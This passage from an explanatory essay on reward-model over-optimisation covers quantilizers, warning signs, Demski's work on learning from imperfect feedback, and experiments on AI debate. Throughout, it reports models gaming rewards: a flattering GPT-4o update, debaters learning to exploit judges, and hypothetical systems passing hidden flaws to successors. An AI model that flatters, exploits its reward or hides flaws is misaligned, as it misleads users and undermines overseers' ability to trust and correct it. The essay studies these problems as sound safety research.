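A different approach is to stop looking for the single best answer. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer, which ranks the answers a trusted source would give, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. The trusted source might be a careful person or the model before training. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal.

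The appeal of this method is that it limits the harm even if the ranking is badly wrong. Say that a starting model gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 times and a quantilizer samples from the top 10% by score. Of 10,000 typical answers, 1,000 are in the top 10%. In the worst case, the reward model loves the disastrous answer and puts it among them, and the quantilizer then picks it once in 1,000 times. In general, no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so if c is the original chance of disaster,

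chance of disaster ≤ c / q = 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

The same argument shows that expected harm of any kind is at most ten times its original level. This limit holds wherever the scores came from, so it covers mistakes by the judges as well as by the reward model. Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Best-of-10 sampling has the same limit on disasters, since the answer it picks is one of ten ordinary draws.

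The guarantee is much less useful for common faults. If 5% of a starting model's critiques are subtly misleading, up to half of the top 10% could be misleading, and if 10% are, all of the top 10% could be. Even rare disasters could rise from 100 to 1,000 a day in a system that answers a million prompts a day.

Quantilizers also give up capability. If only one answer in 100,000 solves a hard problem, finding it requires a q of about 0.00001, and the bound on a 1-in-10,000 disaster then exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Demski adds in *Recursive Quantilizers II* that the risk multiplies when one quantilizer works on the output of another. Two rounds at 10% could raise a 1-in-10,000 risk to as much as 1 in 100. MIRI mentions further problems with repeated decisions, and with settings where ordinary actions already have very good or very bad consequences. The method also depends on having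 a trusted source to begin with. For essays and advice, the starting model is a plausible choice if people have already read many thousands of its answers without finding a disaster.

### Signs to watch for

Without a gold curve, a developer has to combine several weaker signs:

| What to track | Worrying pattern | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdicts from fresh judges | They agree less and less with the reward model's rankings while its scores rise | Mistakes that most judges make |
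| Careful verdicts on a small sample | Quick approval rises but careful approval doesn't | Mistakes that survive careful thought |
| Length and expressed confidence | Both grow on prompts that have not become harder | Faults in short, modest answers |
| Several reward models | Their scores for the same answers drift apart | Errors that all of them share |
| Variety | Answers to different prompts become alike | Faults that vary from prompt to prompt |

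For work without a specification, the most informative comparison is between quick and careful verdicts. Suppose judges given five minutes approve of 60% of critiques before training and 75% afterwards, while judges given an hour approve of 50% both times. Training has then made the policy better at satisfying hurried judges but not at writing critiques.

Length and confidence are easy to measure, but penalising them directly can hide a fault without fixing it. The same is true of any warning sign added to the reward, so it is sensible to keep some measures out of training. Simple counts can also reveal faults. Chandna and colleagues began to suspect the original experiment when they saw that their policy nearly always chose the same letter, which neither the reward nor the accuracy would have shown.

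Researchers have also looked for signs of failure inside the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared a policy's internal states when it processed over-optimised and normal answers. The states were much more alike within each kind of answer than between the two kinds. Developers could use this similarity to find more examples of a known fault, but it is less clear that it would reveal a new one. Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that had been nearly perfect on a model trained to write deliberately flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model's faulty programs.

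Reading the answers is still necessary. A developer could have two or three experienced people read fifty answers from each saved copy of the policy, without seeing the scores, and write down anything that seems off before discussing it. Vague complaints are worth recording, because the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were right before anyone could say exactly why.

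## Letting the feedback itself be corrected

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, its staff had realised that a thumbs-up from a user meant less than the training procedure assumed. The model could not have made that correction itself, because the reward treated every thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer. *Learning Normativity*, the 2020 essay in which Demski compared learning norms to learning a language, asks for a learner that could. Its requirements fall into three groups:

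- No feedback is perfect. Any label, rule or demonstration may be wrong, so people should be able to give feedback with a degree of doubt attached, and the learner should be able to revise its view of what the feedback meant.
- No loss function is perfect. Developers can't write down exactly what a system should aim for, or exactly how it should learn what to aim for, and so on upwards. The system should therefore learn at every level and share what it learns between levels.
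- Feedback should cover how the system reached an answer as well as the answer. It should reach the whole process, including the part that takes in feedback, and the system should generalise from it.

Demski thinks that each requirement may be achievable separately, and that the hard part is meeting all of them in one system.

### Three ways to take in a doubtful label

Suppose that 1% of a model's essays contain an invented quotation, and a rater flags one essay for this fault. The simplest learner treats the flag as certain. Under a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone instead sets the new probability, for example at 80%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, called virtual evidence, sets only the strength of the evidence:

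new odds = strength × old odds

If raters flag essays with invented quotations four times as often as other essays, a flag has a strength of 4 and raises the odds that an essay has invented quotations from, for example, 1:99 to 4:99.

| How the learner takes in the flag | Chance of an invented quotation | After a second, independent flag |
|---|---|---|
| Certain label | 100% | 100% |
| Jeffrey update to 80% | 80% | 80% |
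| Virtual evidence of strength 4 | 4% | 14% |

Jacobs (2019), in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting an estimate and Pearl's as improving it. In Jacobs's example, someone reads a medical test in the dark with 80% certainty. Jeffrey's rule puts the patient's chance of disease at 12%, and Pearl's at 3%. The order of the evidence can also change the result under Jeffrey's rule, but not under Pearl's. If one rater's verdict sets the probability at 80% and a later rater's sets it at 30%, a learner using Jeffrey's rule ends up at 30%.

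Demski prefers virtual evidence. A Jeffrey update is right only if whoever chose the 80% had already accounted for everything else, including how rare invented quotations are. With either rule, later evidence can still lead the learner to conclude that the quotation was real, whereas no evidence can lower a probability of 100%.

But neither rule lets the learner reinterpret the flag. Suppose it later discovers that this rater flags any quotation from an author she hasn't heard of. Before she flagged the essay, her habit had no bearing on whether the quotation was real. Both rules preserve that independence, so learning about her habit afterwards doesn't change the learner's estimate of whether the quotation is real. New evidence about the essay can outweigh the flag, but the learner can't remove the flag's influence.

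Such misreadings are common. Demski notes that people who call something weird may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad, and that people who say they don't understand often mean that they disagree. A label should also remain useful if the learner abandons the categories behind it. For example, a system might decide that the distinction between fruit and vegetables isn't useful, but it could still learn something about tomatoes from the labels.

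A developer could instead treat only the rater's click as certain, and give the learner a model of why raters click. Demski accepts that the learner can then use ordinary probability theory to reinterpret the feedback, provided that the model is right. One reader of the essay suggested having the learner assume that people are trying to communicate. For example, in the word game Codenames, "blue" could be a hint for "sky" and "sapphire" or for "sky" and "water", but a player who meant the second pair would probably have said "weather". Demski liked the idea but objected to building it in, because the system could never get beyond that one model of communication. The reader largely agreed.

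### Learning how to learn

The same difficulty recurs whenever a developer leaves part of the problem to the learner. If nobody can write down what makes an essay good, the system can learn it from people's choices. But then someone has to specify how choices relate to quality, and the Armstrong–Mindermann theorem implies that the choices alone won't determine this relation. The system could learn the relation too, perhaps from examples of choices that people regret. Someone then has to specify how to learn from regrets, and those can also be mistaken.

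Demski thinks each step improves something, because people can give useful though imperfect feedback at every level. Stopping at any level would leave in place a rule that nobody fully trusts. Since no one can build an infinite stack of separate learners, Demski proposes a single learner for all the levels, so that a lesson from one applies to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly every level, and so is distrust of hasty judgements, whether about an essay, a rater or a method of choosing raters.

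In a 2021 peer review on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman found none of the ways of stopping the regress satisfying. Learning what people really mean by their feedback restates the problem, since no feedback about their meaning is fully reliable either. If one principle governs all the levels, it is unclear what would correct its use. A learner that judges itself depends heavily on where it starts, and two such learners might never agree. The reviewers didn't count this against the essay, which set out open problems without claiming to solve them.

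They were more critical of its main example. Journalism and fiction treat facts differently, and readers of different genres want different things, so language has no single correct usage for a learner to approach. They thought a superhuman writer would be one that outperformed people at many tasks, each with its own norms. This correction is fair, and it suggests that a reward model for writing needs to account for the kind of writing it is scoring. It only slightly weakens the argument about feedback, because an editor who applies the standards of news reports can still misjudge one.

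### Feedback on how the system reached an answer

A learner might conclude either that good critiques are sound or that they are the ones raters will approve. The second hypothesis predicts ratings better because it also predicts the raters' mistakes, so more ratings will never lead the learner to reject it. Demski proposes letting people mark the hypothesis itself as bad.

In ordinary probability theory, a person can delete a hypothesis, but the learner learns nothing about the other hypotheses from the deletion. Suppose the learner has ten equally likely hypotheses about what makes a critique good, and five of them are different ways of pleasing raters. If a person finds and deletes one of those five, the probability of each remaining hypothesis, including the four bad ones, rises from 10% to 11.1%, so people would have to find every bad hypothesis themselves.

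An obvious improvement is to add an overseer that learns from such deletions which kinds of hypothesis to distrust. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski objects that nobody can then give feedback on the overseer's own hypotheses, which are just as likely to be bad. One reader thought that a couple of people could solve this in a few years of part-time work, by having a system keep a log of its thoughts and adding a component that judges the log and sometimes modifies itself. Demski agreed that the problem might not take years to solve, but explained that if hypotheses judge one another, how far the system trusts a hypothesis can depend on how far it already trusts that same hypothesis. A single observation that discredits one hypothesis would also change the standing of all those that hypothesis had judged good or bad, and it is unclear what rule should govern these changes.

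People also have to see the process before they can comment on it. Demski thinks it is unrealistic to expect them to see it without powerful tools for inspecting models. Demski expects people to label only simple examples, so the system would have to generalise from these to cases people can't follow.

### Recursive quantilizers

To show that the requirements were not simply impossible, Demski sketched a system that meets some of them. A basic quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a trusted source produces, so a bad score can do only limited harm. Demski's idea was to choose the score and the source in the same way. The second version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, selects question-answering systems. Each can answer ordinary questions, but can also propose a way of scoring other systems and a safe source to draw them from. The procedure is:

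1. People supply a first source of fairly safe systems and a first scoring rule, which takes all their feedback literally.
2. A quantilizer draws systems from this source, ranks them by the rule and picks at random from the top. Its picks form a new source.
3. The quantilizer draws two systems from the new source. One proposes a new scoring rule, and the other proposes a new source.
4. The quantilizer selects again, using both proposals.
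5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until another round makes no difference.

To make this affordable, a developer would train a faster model to imitate the result of each round before starting the next.

A rater might write "unclear" on critiques she disagrees with. The first scoring rule applies her comments literally. A few rounds later, the rule may come from a system that has learned her habit and interprets the same comments as disagreement. In theory, people keep control because the first round always uses their feedback literally. If they have marked ignoring raters as bad, systems that ignore raters fail in that round, and so do systems that would give such systems high scores.

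The first version did not reinterpret feedback this way, because it turned each piece of feedback into a permanent change. It also judged the starting systems only by their later results. Harmful systems could therefore choose innocent-looking successors with hidden flaws and then disappear, leaving nothing for people to mark down.

Demski found deeper problems with the approach, including that repeated selection compounds the risk of disaster unless later rounds get better at spotting danger. If the first round carried a 0.1% risk and each later round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 0.2%, but Demski had no argument that the risk would fall that quickly.

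Errors can also spread, because a poor scoring rule selects poor systems, which then propose more poor rules. Many sets of values are as self-consistent as the intended one, so the first source may contain more systems with the wrong values than the quantilizer selects in total, in which case the usual guarantee gives no protection. Demski suggested drawing only systems similar to the current one and stopping when they no longer improve. But a system could answer nearly every question as the current one does and differ only in how it would score its successors. A half-trained system might also stop listening to people on matters where it was sure they were wrong. By the end of the essay, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong place to start.

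### How many levels people can judge

Rohin Shah doubted that people could give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels. When people think about how to judge judgements, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. A rater can say that a critique is wrong, and perhaps that tired raters' feedback should count for less, but she probably has nothing useful to say about how a system should learn to revise its rules about tired raters.

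Demski answered that the system only needs to be able to accept feedback at every level, and that some comments, such as a warning against manipulating people, apply to all levels at once. Shah asked whether five levels would then be enough if people had nothing to say about the sixth. Demski still wanted more levels, because the system should work out what people would say if they could keep more of them in mind. The proposal therefore depends on a guess about idealised judgement, which was also the difficulty with Christiano's proposal to leave decision theory to reflection.

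Shah also saw a dilemma about timing. If early feedback determines how the system reads later feedback, an early mistake could become permanent, but if the order makes no difference, the system can't learn to read feedback better. Demski proposed restarting training with all the feedback whenever more arrives, so that the system reads every comment literally in the first round and more carefully later. Demski admitted that constant restarts would be impractical, and the two never fully resolved the issue.

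Shah and Demski disagreed most about whether any of this is necessary. Shah pointed out that a model can learn to understand instructions sensibly even if its training interprets feedback crudely, and he preferred to repair methods as they fail. Demski replied that a fixed way of interpreting feedback that works for current systems would go badly wrong in much more capable ones. For essays and critiques today, Shah's approach is more practical, and OpenAI noticed the problem with its GPT-4o update and reversed it within days. The approach works less well for mistakes that nearly all raters share, because nobody notices that something needs repair.

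Demski continued the work in a sequence of ten essays, *Pointing at Normativity*. The entry on complete feedback replaces quantilizers with a market of competing predictors. The trainer can add any predictor to the market, and so can argue against anything the system believes, including the idea that whatever earns reward is good. Demski considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient, since the trainer still has to spot the bad idea. One reader warned that if raters really do approve of flattery, a system that trains for accurate predictions will tend to relearn that belief after the trainer has marked it down.

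### Critiques and debate

Developers can also give judges more help in deciding, which requires no new theory of learning. A model can point out an answer's faults in a written critique, or two models can debate, each defending a different answer, and the judge picks the winner. The hope behind debate is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones.

This hope is difficult to test on philosophical questions. Researchers can compare judges' accuracy with and without help when a question has a known answer, but otherwise they can only see that verdicts have changed. A rater who raises her mark for an argument from 0.2 to 0.8 after a debate may have understood it better, or a skilful debater may have talked her into it. Researchers could compare her mark with the verdicts of people who spent hours on the argument. They could also plant a flaw in a sound argument and see whether a critique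 helps raters find it. But someone still has to judge that the original argument was sound, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

A dishonest debater can also produce arguments too complicated to check. In one form of debate, a debater defends an answer by splitting the question into smaller claims, and the opponent chooses one to dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that the debater can split an easy question into claims so hard that the opponent fails to find the false one, even knowing there is one. With 100 such claims, an opponent choosing at random would pick the false one 1% of the time.

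As a remedy, the paper has the opponent, now called the estimator, give each claim a probability. The first debater, the prover, picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator can express doubt without locating the flaw. For example, if it gives each of 100 independent claims a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 13%. This method reduces the problem, but in philosophy even the smallest claims may rest on a disputed intuition, and the judge has no correct answers to check the probabilities against.

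*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that debate helps people. In the study, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. Other judges questioned a single adviser, which had to defend one statement whether or not it was true.

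| Judges and type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so debate moved individual judges from below chance to slightly above it. The group with a single adviser started ten points higher, so the two groups differed less in final accuracy than in gains. When the final question was about a related claim the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, a change small enough to be random variation. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be random variation.

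When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, those who were right but outnumbered gave up their answers more often than those who were wrong and outnumbered corrected theirs. More diverse panels showed the reverse. Developers who let raters discuss their disagreements should therefore choose raters with different training.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to testing debate on contested questions. Some of its judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and others were sceptical of it, and both groups assessed claims about the disease. Judges in both groups reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with a single adviser, and fewer judges abandoned a correct answer. The benefits were largest for those who accepted the consensus. These questions divide the public, but researchers could still score the verdicts against established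 facts, which they couldn't do for a dispute about utilitarianism.

Debate doesn't prevent rhetoric from influencing judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about four detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. Across 369 participants, this moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The uncertainty range was 2.9 to 14.2 points, and no single technique had a clear effect. The study kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so these techniques probably have less effect on average. But training would select for persuasive tricks in much the same way.

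Most of these experiments test debate as an aid to judgement, and only a few researchers have trained models with it. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 experiment gave the first evidence that debate training leads to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback. In another experiment, debate training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues also cite a finding that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. The best models in August 2026 were still well below the ceiling on philosophical critiques, so debate may help an untrained rater of these critiques more than an expert.

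### What developers already do

Recursive quantilizers still exist only as a theoretical design, and Demski described even the first version as needing a great deal of computation. Parts of the wider proposal are closer to current practice. A Bradley–Terry reward model already treats each choice as uncertain evidence, and a judge trained on a bell curve around each expert's score treats the scores the same way.

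People mostly reinterpret feedback by hand. When raters revise a mark after discussion, Cooper and colleagues have them record the reason in a comment. If a rater found a critique very unclear, one of the researchers' measures uses only her clarity and overall marks, because she may not have understood it well enough to judge the rest. Raters could see where each critique came from when they gave some of the early marks, but the researchers hid the source once they realised it could influence them. A reward model that treats all marks alike can't allow for this, but one that was also given what each rater had seen could learn how much to discount the early marks.

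A system can learn how to evaluate as well as what to prefer, but the learning usually stops there. For example, a developer can train one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. Both models still train on a fixed reward for predicting people's choices. Raters can also give feedback on process by marking a model's written reasoning or explaining what was wrong with it, but the writing may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Standard methods give raters no way to correct the part of the system that interprets their ratings. Developers make those corrections when they rewrite the instructions or decide that a signal has too much influence.

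Developers can make feedback easier to correct by recording more than the score. A useful record includes who gave the rating, when, how long they took, what they could see and, in their own words, why they chose as they did. If some raters turn out to have written "unclear" when they disagreed, developers can then reinterpret thousands of old labels instead of discarding them.
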